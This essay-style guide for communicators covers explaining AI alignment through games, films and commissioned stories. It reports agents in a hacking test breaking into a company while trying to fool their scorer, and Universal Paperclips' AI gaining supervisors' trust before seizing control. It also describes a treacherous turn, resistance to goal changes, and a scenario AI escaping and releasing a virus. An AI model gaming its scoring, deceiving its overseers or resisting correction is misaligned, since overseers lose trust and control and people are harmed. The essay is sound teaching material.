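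BioWare's figures suggest that many players sympathized with the geth. In the third game, Shepard has to settle a new war between the geth and the quarians. Among players who had finished the game by 2013, 37% sided with the geth and 27% with the quarians, according to Kotaku Australia. Windows Central's *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies at heart* reports that 80% made peace between them in the later *Legendary Edition*. But peace also brings Shepard the help of both fleets. *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (2023), a study of moral choices in games, observes that games often reward the player for a character's selfless act. Players can therefore make peace for practical reasons, without having any opinion about the rights of machines.

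Still, a speaker who mentions the geth should expect someone to ask whether it would be wrong to switch off a real AI. Philosophers have mostly tried to answer this question by asking whether AI systems are sentient, although *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a different approach. The public may be less used to thinking about it. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people tend to see AI systems such as ChatGPT more as agents that can do right or wrong than as beings that can be wronged.

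The speaker doesn't have to settle the question to explain alignment, because whether people can wrong an AI is separate from whether it is dangerous. An AI could have a badly specified goal with or without feelings. Mistreatment wasn't why the Intelligence attacked the Leviathans, so treating it better wouldn't have saved them. Audience members who conclude from the geth that being nice to AI is enough to make it safe have learned the wrong lesson about alignment, even if they are right to care about how we treat machines.

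A short talk for an audience that doesn't know the games is better without the geth, because they need a lot of background and usually lead to a discussion about rights.

### Players who reject the ending

Players complained so much about the ending that BioWare released an extended version in June 2012. Shamus Young (2016), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, argues that the final explanation contradicts the rest of the story. The Intelligence says it harvests civilizations because their machines would otherwise destroy them, but the geth were peaceful until the Reapers influenced them, and EDI repeatedly risks her life for the crew. He notes that the only AIs that seem to threaten organics are the ones meant to save them from AI. He also complains that the player has to accept the Intelligence's premise or turn the game off.

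Some of his readers partly defended the Intelligence. One thought that self-improving AI would almost inevitably doom humanity, but agreed that the games make a poor case for this and should have shown an AI wiping out a civilization. Players only hear from the Leviathan that this happened, while they spend hours with friendly geth and EDI.

Shamus Young's criticism is aimed at what the Intelligence believes about machines. Even if he is right, the gap between "preserve life" and what the Leviathans wanted remains. If the Intelligence only had false beliefs, better information might stop it, but a misspecified goal would remain even if it knew everything. A speaker who answers Young by saying that the Intelligence is more frightening because it keeps killing for a false reason would be confusing these two problems.

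It is therefore safer to use the conversation with the Leviathan and leave out the ending. If a listener complains about the ending anyway, the speaker can agree that it is a mess and say that the argument doesn't depend on it, rather than waste time defending BioWare's writing. A listener who dislikes the whole story will probably learn more from the call center example.

### A sample explanation

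The following explanation takes about a minute to say and is meant for people who may not have played the games:

An AI system can follow its instructions and still cause a disaster, because people rarely manage to say everything they want. In *Mass Effect*, for example, the Leviathans live on tribute from other species that keep dying out, so they build an AI and tell it to preserve life at any cost. It preserves civilizations by killing their people and storing what's left inside machines, starting with the Leviathans, who wanted living subjects but had only asked for preserved life. The game doesn't prove that this will happen, and a real AI wouldn't need the speeches or the fleet of giant warships. But real AI agents have done something harmful that nobody asked for, without needing to hate anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents a hacking test scored by a computer program, and some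 of them broke into another company while looking for ways to fool the scorer.

It has several weak points:

- **"Follow its instructions."** The Intelligence takes an order too literally, but OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat. A listener may object that they disobeyed. The speaker then has to explain that both cases have a gap between what people wanted and what they specified. For the agents, the gap was in the scoring program.
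- **"Live on tribute."** The Leviathans are tyrants, so some people will feel that they got what they deserved. That turns an example of a bad instruction into a story about punishment. Leaving out the tribute would avoid this, but it would also remove the reason why they wanted their subjects alive.
- **"Storing what's left."** This sounds so stupid that listeners may expect a more intelligent AI to know better. They need to hear that the Intelligence knew its makers would object.
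- **"Broke into another company."** A break-in is very far from the end of a civilization. The example shows that a misspecified goal can lead to harm nobody asked for, and it says nothing about how likely a catastrophe is.

The explanation also leaves out why a system might resist being switched off. Adding that would probably make it too long, and a listener who has understood the first idea can ask about the second. Only a trial can show whether people do understand the first idea.

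### Clips followed by discussion

A speaker with an hour or more can show the scenes instead of summarizing them. *The communication format, Science & Cinema* (Walter, Treiber and colleagues, 2026) describes an event that does this with films in five blocks over about 90 minutes. Each block starts with 5 to 10 minutes of clips on one theme, then a moderator asks a scientist what the films got right and wrong. The audience joins in at the end. The researchers chose clips over a whole film because a full-length story may absorb people more but distract them from the science.

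They tested the format on climate change, with clips from films such as *The Day After Tomorrow*, *Waterworld* and *Snowpiercer*. They held the event once in a university lecture hall and once in a cinema, and 95 of the 124 visitors completed the questionnaires. People enjoyed it, with average ratings of 6.2 out of 7 at the university and 5.7 at the cinema. About two thirds agreed that they had gained knowledge. Respondents' general concern about climate change didn't increase, but it was already high before the event, at 5.8 out of 7, and was 5.5 afterwards.

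This is an encouraging sign that the audience enjoyed the event, but weak evidence that they learned from it. Walter and colleagues asked people whether they felt they knew more, but didn't test their knowledge or use a control group. They also admit that some questions suggested the desired answer. Nearly everyone who came was well educated, and most were already worried about the subject. In a group discussion with five participants, one said the event had almost been reassuring, because the scientist's account was more nuanced than expected and the problem still seemed solvable. A speaker on AI risk might get the same reaction after contrasting the Reapers with real systems, which wouldn't be a failure if the person now understands the risk better.

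A *Mass Effect* version could use three blocks: the conversation with the Leviathan, the quarians' attempt to shut down the geth, and Joker freeing EDI. After each clip, the moderator should ask why the AI did what it did, before the expert explains anything. The answers will show whether people attribute the AI's behavior to its goals or to hatred. Without such a question, the discussion can easily move away from alignment. The Australian National University has paired films with expert panels since 2022, and its screening of *Ex Machina* led to questions about artificial intelligence, embodiment and gender, which are worthwhile subjects but different from alignment.

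One participant in the group discussion wanted the scientist to talk more directly about the clips in the later blocks, where he had moved on to general issues. An AI researcher will also be tempted to move on to general issues. The participants also responded well when they could connect a film to something nearby, such as dying forests in Germany, so an AI event could include a failure of a chatbot or an automated decision that audience members have experienced.

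The format gives the expert a lot of authority over what the clips mean. Walter and colleagues suggest bringing in a second expert or giving the audience more time. This matters even more for AI risk, because experts disagree about it far more than climate scientists disagree about warming. One of the two guests could be a researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely. The organizers should also brief both guests on separating findings from opinions. Well before the event, they should get permission to show the footage.

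## Using games in which the player makes the decisions

In *Mass Effect*, other characters have built the AIs and given them their orders before Shepard meets them, so the player mostly deals with the consequences. In some other games, the player decides whether to build the AI, or plays as the AI, and may make the mistake that a speaker would otherwise have to describe.

Procedural rhetoric, a term from the game scholar and designer Ian Bogost, is persuasion through the rules of a game and what they let the player do. King, in *Procedural Rhetorics / Rhetoric's Procedures*, quotes Bogost's definition of it as "the art of persuasion through rule-based representations and interactions". Bogost's *The Rhetoric of Video Games* (2008) starts with *Animal Crossing*, a gentle game about moving to a village of animals. A shopkeeper sells the player a house on credit. Paying off the loan leads to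 a bigger house and a bigger loan, and the player usually wants the space because the old house is full of furniture. Players learn how debt works by wanting the next house, without a character having to explain it.

The same could be true of AI risk. A film can show a company rushing out a dangerous AI, and the audience can decide that its managers are greedy fools. A player about to lose a race may do the same without being greedy or foolish, and will then understand why someone might. But a game's rules are also claims about how the world works, and players can absorb them without asking whether they are true.

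### Universal Paperclips

Arun points out in *Let's make paperclips!* that Bostrom's paperclip maximizer could use up the resources people need without hating anyone. Its goal is deliberately dull, so listeners can't blame the disaster on a wicked aim. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that paperclips stir little emotion, unlike a goal such as curing cancer.

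In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that Frank Lantz released in October 2017, the player is that AI. The first screen has a counter at zero and a button for making a paperclip. The game then goes through four stages:

1. The player sells paperclips and buys machines that make more of them.
2. The AI's human supervisors come to trust it, and the player uses their trust to add processors and memory. Making more paperclips earns trust, but so does curing cancer or giving the supervisors money.
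3. With enough trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, flying advertisements that put humanity under the AI's control. Customers and prices disappear from the screen, and the whole Earth becomes raw material.
4. Probes that copy themselves spread through space and turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

The second stage is the most useful for teaching alignment. The player cures cancer for the reward, but the supervisors would see only a helpful machine. Someone who has done this will probably find a chatbot's good manners less reassuring. The player also understands that people don't want to become paperclips, but continues because the paperclip count is still rising.

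Some players become very attached to that number. Vice describes a man who got choked up and asked a friend to hold his hand as the game's counter of the explored universe neared its end. But not every player feels like the AI. In Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a critic says that after a few hours of play they felt more like an amateur researcher lending computer power to a confined AI so it could rehearse an extinction.

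The player never meets the person who asked for paperclips or finds out what that person wanted, so the game illustrates a misspecified goal less clearly than the call center example does. The supervisors also never try to switch the AI off, so the player has no reason to resist shutdown. The game can't continue until the player releases the HypnoDrones, so some people will see the release as a plot twist rather than as something an AI would do to make more paperclips.

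The game probably has the widest reach of the three designs covered here, because anyone with a browser can play it without knowing about AI. Vice reported that it spread across the internet "like a virus". It takes hours to finish, so a teacher with a single lesson would need to assign it as homework or show a game saved just before the third stage.

### The superintelligence mod for Civilization V

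*Civilization V* is a strategy game in which each player leads a civilization from ancient times into the future. In January 2018, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a mod, an add-on that changes the game's rules. The developer Shai Shapira published it with guidance from CSER's Shahar Avin, according to Gamereactor's *Postapocalyptic AI mod will wipe out humans in Civilization V*. Avin said in MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* that the researchers wanted to test their own understanding of the risk from AI and see how players responded to it. They also meant the mod as outreach.

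Normally a player can win through science by sending a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. In the mod, the first civilization to collect enough AI research points wins instead. Research centers produce these points, but every center on the map also adds to a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everyone loses. Players can slow the counter by building safety centers, but the technology for these arrives later than the technology for research.

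The rules encourage a race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are ten research centers and each adds one point of risk per turn, so the counter will reach 800 in 80 turns. A player who owns two of them builds two more. This doubles the player's research but increases the shared risk added each turn by only a fifth, and disaster now comes after about 67 turns. If every player reasons this way and doubles their centers, it comes after 40. Players can bring disaster closer without wanting it or neglecting their own interests.

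A player can follow the mod's rules and still miss its main lesson, because the race may never start. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* was so far ahead of his rivals that he felt no pressure to take risks and could wait for the safety centers. He also wasn't tempted by military AI, which would have given him an advantage in war but increased the risk. He partly blamed the difficulty setting, which he found too easy.

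The mod also does little to explain why a superintelligence would turn on people. The reviewer discovered its detailed encyclopedia entries on this only after his game, and suggested adding an adviser character to bring up the arguments at the right moments. He didn't think the mod exaggerated the threat, but he worried that players would dismiss a danger nobody had explained to them. Mike Cook, who created the game-designing AI Angelina, thought the mod felt more like branding for CSER than a public awareness effort.

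CSER's mod for *Civilization V* has a much narrower audience than *Universal Paperclips*, because people need to own the game, install the mod and play for hours before AI appears. Those who do probably know the ordinary rules well, which at least helps them notice what CSER changed.

### Intelligence Rising and other tabletop exercises

One attraction of tabletop exercises is that a human facilitator can respond to almost anything, while a computer can only offer choices its programmers thought of. EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines these as informal meetings in which an emergency team discusses roles and responses, usually with a facilitator's help.

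Avin also helped create Intelligence Rising, a role-play about competition to develop AI. Teams act as governments, such as those of the US and China, or as AI companies. Each turn, a team assigns its talent to research and spends resources such as money or influence on other actions. Research unlocks new products, and the facilitator works out what the actions lead to. Teams can also negotiate, which is the most valuable part of the game because a player who has promised another team to slow down must decide whether to trust that team to do the same.

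In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They report that races between teams were destabilizing, and that teams often made international agreements but found them hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

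These observations come from the game's organizers, some of whom designed it. They may well have noticed real patterns in how people negotiate, but the rules also produce patterns. If a game rewards the team that gets ahead, most teams will race in all 43 sessions, and another 43 sessions wouldn't show whether real governments have the same incentives. The facilitators also can't tell how much players learned just from running the game. They would need to ask players the same questions before and after it.

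Players of Intelligence Rising learn more about why institutions take risks than about why an AI would pursue the wrong goal, so the game is a poor substitute for an explanation of alignment. It also reaches few people at a time. Even with 20 players each, 43 games would have reached only 860. The designers may care more about who plays than how many, since CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes the game as a way for decision-makers to test their assumptions. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game that would suit a classroom better.

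The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a tabletop exercise based on that scenario in which someone plays the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon with about a dozen participants, whose roles included a US president, the president's chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety community. The writer played a rogue AI. The exercise could teach something that Intelligence Rising leaves out, because the person playing the AI has to work out when to cooperate and when to hide the AI's intentions. But people bring human motives to the role, and a bored player may betray everyone for entertainment. The facilitator should give the AI a written goal at the start and ask the player afterwards how each move served it. The writer says in his title that the exercise changed his thinking, but an enthusiastic volunteer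 isn't a typical member of the public.

Other organizers have adapted the format for different groups:

- Hogeschool van Amsterdam, a Dutch university of applied sciences, ran a three-hour game called *Age of Intelligence* for 30 students and staff in December 2024. Five teams played world powers and technology companies, while an environmental activist and an investigative journalist made trouble for them.
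- Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a crisis over artificial general intelligence in China. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments and had to decide whether to trust incomplete intelligence. They practiced responding to a rival's AI, which is useful but doesn't require anyone to understand alignment.
- *Rehearsing the Future* introduces a free online exercise that one person can play against an AI-run simulation. Its makers want to bring tabletop exercises to people outside elite groups. A lone player doesn't have to win over other people with interests of their own, however, and that is much of what a group exercise teaches.

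### What researchers have measured

*Video Games and Attitude Change*, by Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, combined studies of games that tell a story and concluded that they do affect players' attitudes toward the topics they depict, though it described the evidence as limited. The result is encouraging for a designer planning a story about AI, but less informative about *Universal Paperclips* or the *Civilization* mod, which rely mainly on rules. If a game has both a story and rules, a change in players' attitudes doesn't show which of them caused it.

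*Can video games change attitudes towards history?*, by Kolek, Šisler and colleagues, measured how long a game's effect on attitudes lasts. Participants played *Czechoslovakia 38–89: Borderlands*, a game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans after the Second World War. Compared with a control group, players' views of the expulsion became more negative by 0.53 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average player ended up more critical than about 70% of the control group. The difference was still 0.44 in the long term. Players' more general views of the expulsion changed by 0.34 at first, but the long-term difference of 0.16 wasn't statistically significant.

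This suggests that a game about AI could leave people with a lasting opinion about the case it shows and a weaker one about the wider issue. The mod's players might remember that racing to build a superintelligence was a bad idea in *Civilization* without becoming more worried about real companies. This guess is based on a game about a real historical event, which players had better reason to treat as evidence than a game about an invented AI.

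The history game had no significant effect on implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that people may not report when asked. But in *Video games for good*, Li and van Berlo found in a laboratory experiment with 166 people that a game in which players took the perspective of victims of gendered violence increased empathy and reduced implicit bias. The subjects and games differed too much to tell why the results differed. Empathy is a questionable goal for *Universal Paperclips*, where the player takes the perspective of the machine that destroys everyone.

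Of the games about AI covered here, researchers have examined *Detroit: Become Human* (2018) most closely. Players control androids, which humans treat as property, and decide how they respond as more androids become self-aware and demand freedom. For *I Don't Want to Shoot the Android* (2022), Arrambide, MacArthur and colleagues interviewed 19 players and found that they applied their own moral intuitions to decisions in the game. In the *Kill or Spare* experiment, 101 people played for about 55 minutes, faced up to 13 moral decisions and generally preferred the moral option. In interviews for *But They're My Avatar* (2020), players explained their choices partly by the android's emotions and partly by what would work in the game.

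These studies show the attitudes people bring to the game, not how playing changes them. Someone who spares an android may have cared about androids before playing, or may dislike shooting anyone. According to COGconnected's *Detroit* (2018), 67% of respondents to the game's own survey said they would consider a relationship, of an unspecified kind, with an android that looked human. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reports that the early answers came only from media and influencers. The figure can't show that playing made anyone friendlier to androids.

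In an experiment reported in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who saw a video suggesting that robots could have conscious minds felt more comfortable with humanlike robots than people who saw a video arguing the opposite. Both groups thought the robots posed about the same threat to human safety. If games work similarly, a sympathetic portrayal of androids could make players fonder of them without changing how dangerous players think they are.

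### How games mislead and what to discuss afterwards

Most games have to be winnable, or people stop playing. In the *Civilization* mod, a careful player can build enough safety centers and then win with a superintelligence, which suggests that handling AI risk only requires building enough safety measures. Players who stop worrying about the risk counter and manage it like any other resource have drawn this conclusion.

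Players can stop just short of disaster because they know the limit. If disaster comes at 800, a player who stops at 799 is safe. If it could come anywhere between 400 and 1,200 with equal probability, that player would have about a 50% chance of having already lost. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer thought the visible limit misrepresented one of the most worrying things about AI, though he admitted that a long game with a sudden, unpredictable ending wouldn't be much fun. A debrief after the game can restore the uncertainty if players discuss what they knew that a real government wouldn't. They knew both the limit and that safety centers work.

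Designers also choose the probabilities. If a facilitator gives the AI a 10% chance of escaping in each of five rounds, it will escape in about 41% of games. With a 2% chance per round, it will escape in about 10%. Two groups could therefore make identical decisions and form opposite impressions of how dangerous AI is. If a player says "We cooperated and still lost" as though the game were evidence about the real world, the facilitator should tell the group what the odds were and who chose them, then replay the final round with different odds.

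Revealing the other teams' secret actions at the end also helps players see whether they lost because of a rival's broken promise or an unlucky roll. *AGI development role-playing game*, which gives rules for a home-made version of Intelligence Rising, suggests this as an optional ending. It also makes declaring a winner optional, and a teacher may prefer to skip that step.

Players who want to win will look for the strategy that scores best, even if it makes no sense in the story. They may sign a treaty just to slow down the other teams, or ignore public welfare because it earns no points. The designer wanted them to think like responsible leaders but rewarded something else, so the game itself has a misspecified goal, and players respond to it roughly as the call center staff do. This makes the failure the easiest one to teach from. The facilitator can ask, "What did you do for points that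 you'd be horrified to see a real government do?" and then point out that nobody at the table had to be malicious.

*Detroit: Become Human* needs a different discussion because its choices concern the androids' struggle for freedom. Bubnowska (2025), in *How decisive are you while playing a video game?*, argues that the game fosters empathy for the androids while steering players toward predetermined outcomes. Players tend to have plenty to say afterward about prejudice and protest, which makes for a good discussion about rights but can leave them with the same wrong lesson about safety as the geth. The facilitator can ask the group to imagine an android that is free, well treated and without feelings, and that someone has told to prevent traffic accidents in Detroit. It could do this by stopping anyone from leaving home. Players who can explain why treating the android kindly wouldn't prevent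 that have understood something about alignment that the game didn't teach them.

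## Writing or commissioning new stories about AI

Most films and games need some correction before they can explain alignment. A charity, broadcaster or campaign group can instead pay for a new story that gets the idea right from the start. The funder first has to decide whether the story should warn of a catastrophe, show a good future with AI, or show harm that AI is already doing.

### Warning, hope or present harm

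A cautionary story is the obvious choice for someone worried about extinction, as long as it explains the cause of the catastrophe better than *The Terminator* does, but it may also put people off. In *Seat at the Table*, a post about her latest short film, the filmmaker Suzy Shepherd says that AI stories, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they demotivate people. This is only her impression, however, and people who watched *The Hunger Games* in experiments didn't become more cynical about politics.

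The case for hopeful stories is that people can't work towards a future they can't picture. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American, and she thinks the same is true of good outcomes. The students in Budapest seem to support her view, since the good futures they imagined rarely went beyond slightly better gadgets. Shepherd, however, says that positive visions do "almost nothing" for her. A more serious problem is that a story set in a happy 2045, where powerful AI does what people want, may skip the hard part of getting it to do so. Such a story can give people something to hope for without explaining why it might not happen.

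For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in fields from computing to literature in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought public stories about AI swung between killer robots and miracle cures. They wanted more stories about ordinary life in the present, such as software that helps to run farms and postal depots, or facial recognition that leads police to stop the people they already stop most often. "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories," one said. Chubb and colleagues think such stories stay untold because they attract less attention and advertising money.

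These stories needn't be boring, though. One interviewee had very poor eyesight and longed for a self-driving car, while their partner distrusted computers and hated the idea. A playwright could build a play around that disagreement. Another interviewee suggested testing any script by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story still makes sense. The test rules out software that loathes humanity but allows software that kills a crew because of its orders.

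The interviews are weaker evidence about which stories are missing, because Chubb and colleagues asked experts for their opinions and didn't count stories. Some of the experts also dismissed advanced AI for reasons that have become less convincing. One scientist said that no system could do "anything like what most humans can do", which was much easier to defend in 2020.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction didn't make people care less about present harms, so a commissioner who cares about extinction doesn't have to treat stories about the present as competition. A story about the present can also explain alignment. For example, a welfare office might set its software to reduce overpayments, and the software might do so by rejecting anyone whose paperwork is complicated. Viewers would see a misspecified goal, a victim and an official who didn't intend the harm, and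 the writer wouldn't have to invent a superintelligence. But such a story can't easily show why a more capable system might resist correction.

### Who has paid for new stories

The Future of Life Institute has funded both hopeful stories and warnings about AI. Its *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 for plausible and attractive futures that include very powerful AI. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which announced that a joint Cambridge team had won second prize, entrants had to describe a world beginning in 2045 by writing stories about a day in the life of its people, answering questions about how it worked and producing a detailed timeline of how it came about. The timeline was a good requirement because explaining how to reach such a future is the hard part, and writers could otherwise skip it.

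About 150 teams or individuals entered the contest, and the institute picked twenty finalists, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* by Wagner, who was a contestant. The institute then made a podcast series, *Imagine A World*, about the eight winning entries and said that it wasn't endorsing any one idea. That was sensible, because people disagree about what a good future is. For example, one imagined world had digital nations without geographic borders, which some listeners would love and others would find dreadful.

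The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. According to Scientific American, the winning script is set in a town where AI serves everybody's needs equally, until a once-in-a-generation murder shakes the residents.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute turned to warnings with *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest whose entrants had to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Nine judges considered more than 180 entries and awarded five prizes of $10,000 and a grand prize of $20,000. The institute added the grand prize because Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* impressed it so much.

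The judges' comments on other entries would be useful to anyone planning something similar. One judge struggled to stay engaged with an animated guide that lasted an hour and 20 minutes. Another played a game about running an AI company and came away confused about how the risks led to harm, which is a serious fault in a game meant to explain that. *ZARA MARS*, a graphic novel about a spaceship captain who talks to her ship's AI, came with a discussion guide for teachers. Most of the judges worked in communications, technology or AI policy, and one was the institute's communications director, so they weren't typical members of the public.

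The institute has an interest in what these stories say. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, told FAD Magazine that Big Tech's "out-of-control race" was putting the public at risk and that art could help educate people about it. The contest brief stated that humanity should expect to lose control of superintelligence "by default", a claim that many AI researchers dispute. The brief recommended reading some counterarguments, but mainly so that entrants could answer skeptical audiences. A later contest from Keep The Future Human, a site named after Aguirre's essay against building superhuman AI, went further by requiring entries to explore or illustrate the essay's key messages.

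Getting people to write stories about AI is fairly easy. The *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* announcement reports between 33 and 40 submissions in about two months, plus about 21 stories and scripts from a writing retreat. Getting people to watch or read the stories is harder. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that people don't really watch short films, and that she had seen friends put interesting ones on YouTube and get 12 views. *Writing Doom*, however, got about half a million views.

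The largest audience came from a YouTube documentary based on *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario is a month-by-month account of an imaginary company that automates its own AI research. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI kills everyone, while in the other, the company slows down and people keep control. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on problems such as AI risk, made the documentary and expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By Christmas 2025 it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing, according to 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). It has since passed 10 million views.

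That works out at a little over nine minutes per view, so many people probably left well before the end. Even so, 80,000 Hours (2025) put the cost at only $0.11 per hour of engagement, including staff time. At that rate, 1.4 million hours would cost about $150,000. But hours of viewing don't show what people understood. The organization also wants some viewers to change careers, so it may measure success by reaching a few hundred talented people instead of informing millions.

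It then adapted the story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to persuade governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In a post announcing the video, 80,000 Hours said it didn't agree with everything in the book and had interviewed people with different views of it, including a congressman and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump.

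AI companies can commission stories too. In 2025 Google and the talent company Range Media Partners started AI on Screen, a program of short films about people living with AI. One of the first, *Sweetwater*, is about a man who encounters a hologram of his dead mother. Google sells AI, so it benefits if audiences see AI as part of family life. Viewers should know who paid for these films, just as they should know that the Future of Life Institute funded *Writing Doom*, but the funding doesn't make any of them dishonest.

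Film studios mostly need to sell tickets. In *Mercy* (2026), a detective has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge. Automated justice is close to what the scholars in 2020 wanted to see on screen. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released in American cinemas the same year, a man from the future recruits diner customers to stop a rogue AI. That plot returns to time travel, which communicators have spent decades trying to separate from AI risk.

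### Telling a story without a villain

A thriller usually has a character with a motive, a conflict the audience can see and a problem the heroes can solve. The argument for AI risk often has none of these. An AI might wreck the world to finish a dull task. Its most dangerous preparations might look like good behavior, and by the time anyone noticed, it might be too late. Writers can add the missing elements by giving the AI a grudge, an army and an off switch, but alignment researchers already complain about films that do this.

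Shepherd made this difficulty the plot of *Writing Doom*. Television executives tell a team of writers to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. One writer thinks the AI would be too easy to defeat, while another thinks defeating it would be impossible. A newcomer who is doing a PhD in machine learning has to explain why a machine would do anything villainous.

One character starts with a chess program that tries to maximize its chance of winning. More computing power would help it win, so if it were intelligent and capable enough, it might take electricity from homes and hospitals, and millions of people would starve. The AI would cause this harm while pursuing its goal, without holding a grudge. Another character objects that the AI would know what people had meant. The reply is that it could know this and still not act on it, just as people use condoms despite knowing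 what their genes "meant" sex to be for.

The conflict is between the writers, so the audience can follow it without seeing the AI. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that she rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror argues with eleven others in a single room. She chose characters of different ages and gave them the objections that viewers like them might have. Each character also approaches the subject through something they already care about. A music lover works out why an AI might refuse to let people change its goal by asking whether he would give up music. His ear for harmony may have evolved to help him find a good place to live, but he wouldn't let anyone take away his love of guitar solos for that reason.

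For the ending, the writers split into a human team and an AI team, and every plan the human team proposes fails. The producers tell them to drop the "super" and write a normal AI story. The newcomer then suggests setting the season in the present, while there is still time to prevent a superintelligence, and the others start proposing research, regulation and international agreements. This gives the heroes something to do other than fight robots. The proposals are rather vague, but a viewer could imagine supporting them.

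The drawback is that people sit at a table and talk for nearly half an hour, and Shepherd admits that some of it is still a lecture. She also had to choose between accuracy and natural speech. One of the safety researchers who checked her script objected to the line that ChatGPT "wants to be helpful", but she kept it because a non-expert character would say it. In the finished film, another character points out that the line is anthropomorphism, which is a good solution because the audience hears both the mistake and the correction.

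Shepherd's experience also shows why one expert isn't enough to check a script. The first researcher approved hers with some changes. About a week before filming, a second told her she had missed the main point, that an AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, which researchers call a treacherous turn. She added an analogy in which a five-year-old inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. All the candidates know they are being watched, and the dishonest ones let the child eat ice cream for dinner.

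The second researcher also objected to a line that Shepherd had copied from the contest's web page. She recalled thinking, "I'm going to leave it in there," because the institute believed it. A funder can therefore influence a script without asking for anything. Shepherd was also uneasy that she could have made an equally good film arguing that AI risk doesn't matter. She considered adding a second machine learning expert who disagrees with the newcomer, but thought plenty of people were already saying that everything was fine. The newcomer does admit that the arguments are "really fuzzy". A commissioner who wants viewers to weigh the argument, and not just accept it, should probably ask for the second expert.

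Yudkowsky and Soares took the opposite approach and put their AI, Sable, at the center of the action. Sable escapes from the company that made it and releases a virus, which gives the audience a visible disaster, but its motive can be hard to follow. One person who watched the 80,000 Hours adaptation praised the production but couldn't tell why the virus stopped after killing 10% of people, or why Sable acted as it did in the section on extinction. In the book, Sable doesn't kill everyone at once because it still needs human workers for a while. A viewer who misses that sees a machine being cruel for no reason, which is roughly what films have always shown.

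The same viewer guessed the point might be that nobody can know what a superintelligence would want. That may be true, but it doesn't help a story much. Another viewer thought the video was too technical for the general public. Both comments come from a forum whose readers already know a lot about AI risk, so newcomers may well have found the video even harder to follow.

For *Seat at the Table*, Shepherd gave her AI a personality. A girl called Eva visits her father's company and imagines its AI system, Liam, as a polite and very bright boy. This gives viewers who know little about AI a character they can care about, but they may feel that restricting or deleting Liam would be cruel, much as many players feel about the geth. A teacher showing the film could ask which of Liam's qualities belong to the system and which come from Eva's imagination.

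### When a detailed story sounds like a forecast

Like the plot of *The Terminator*, even a carefully researched story becomes less likely with every step it adds. Suppose a writer tells one in five steps:

1. A company builds an AI that can do research on its own.
2. The AI has a goal that its makers didn't intend.
3. It hides this during testing.
4. It copies itself to computers outside the company.
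5. It gains so much power that nobody can stop it.

If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone could find every step convincing and should still expect the story not to happen. If the writer adds that the AI escapes by bribing a night-shift technician, and that has a 10% chance given the rest, the probability falls to about 3%, although viewers will probably remember that scene.

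People often think added detail makes a scenario more likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The combination can't be more likely, because every future with both events includes the break. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

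Hopeful stories have the same problem. A timeline that explains how people got from 2022 to a good 2045 has to specify dozens of events, and the chance that they all happen is tiny. Some readers will take a disaster story with dates for a prediction, though few would read a utopia that way.

*AI 2027* gives dates throughout, including one in its title. Its authors call it their best guess and say that predicting such a future in detail is impossible. They argue that the attempt is still worthwhile because writing out a whole scenario exposes questions that people can avoid when they speak in general terms. They also asked other people to write competing scenarios. They have explained that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but that the later years combined were more likely.

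That answer is consistent but hard to fit into a headline. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and less in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that the event won't happen then. Many people who saw the title will never read the explanation. If 2028 arrives without a catastrophe, some of them will conclude that the authors were wrong about the danger as well as the date. 80,000 Hours called its adaptation *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a title that will age better because it doesn't name a year.

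Yudkowsky and Soares can answer differently, because they present Sable's story as one way things could go and predict only its ending. A beginner at chess can't say how Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will beat him, but he can be confident that it will. The newcomer in *Writing Doom* makes the same comparison when the others demand to know how an AI would kill everyone.

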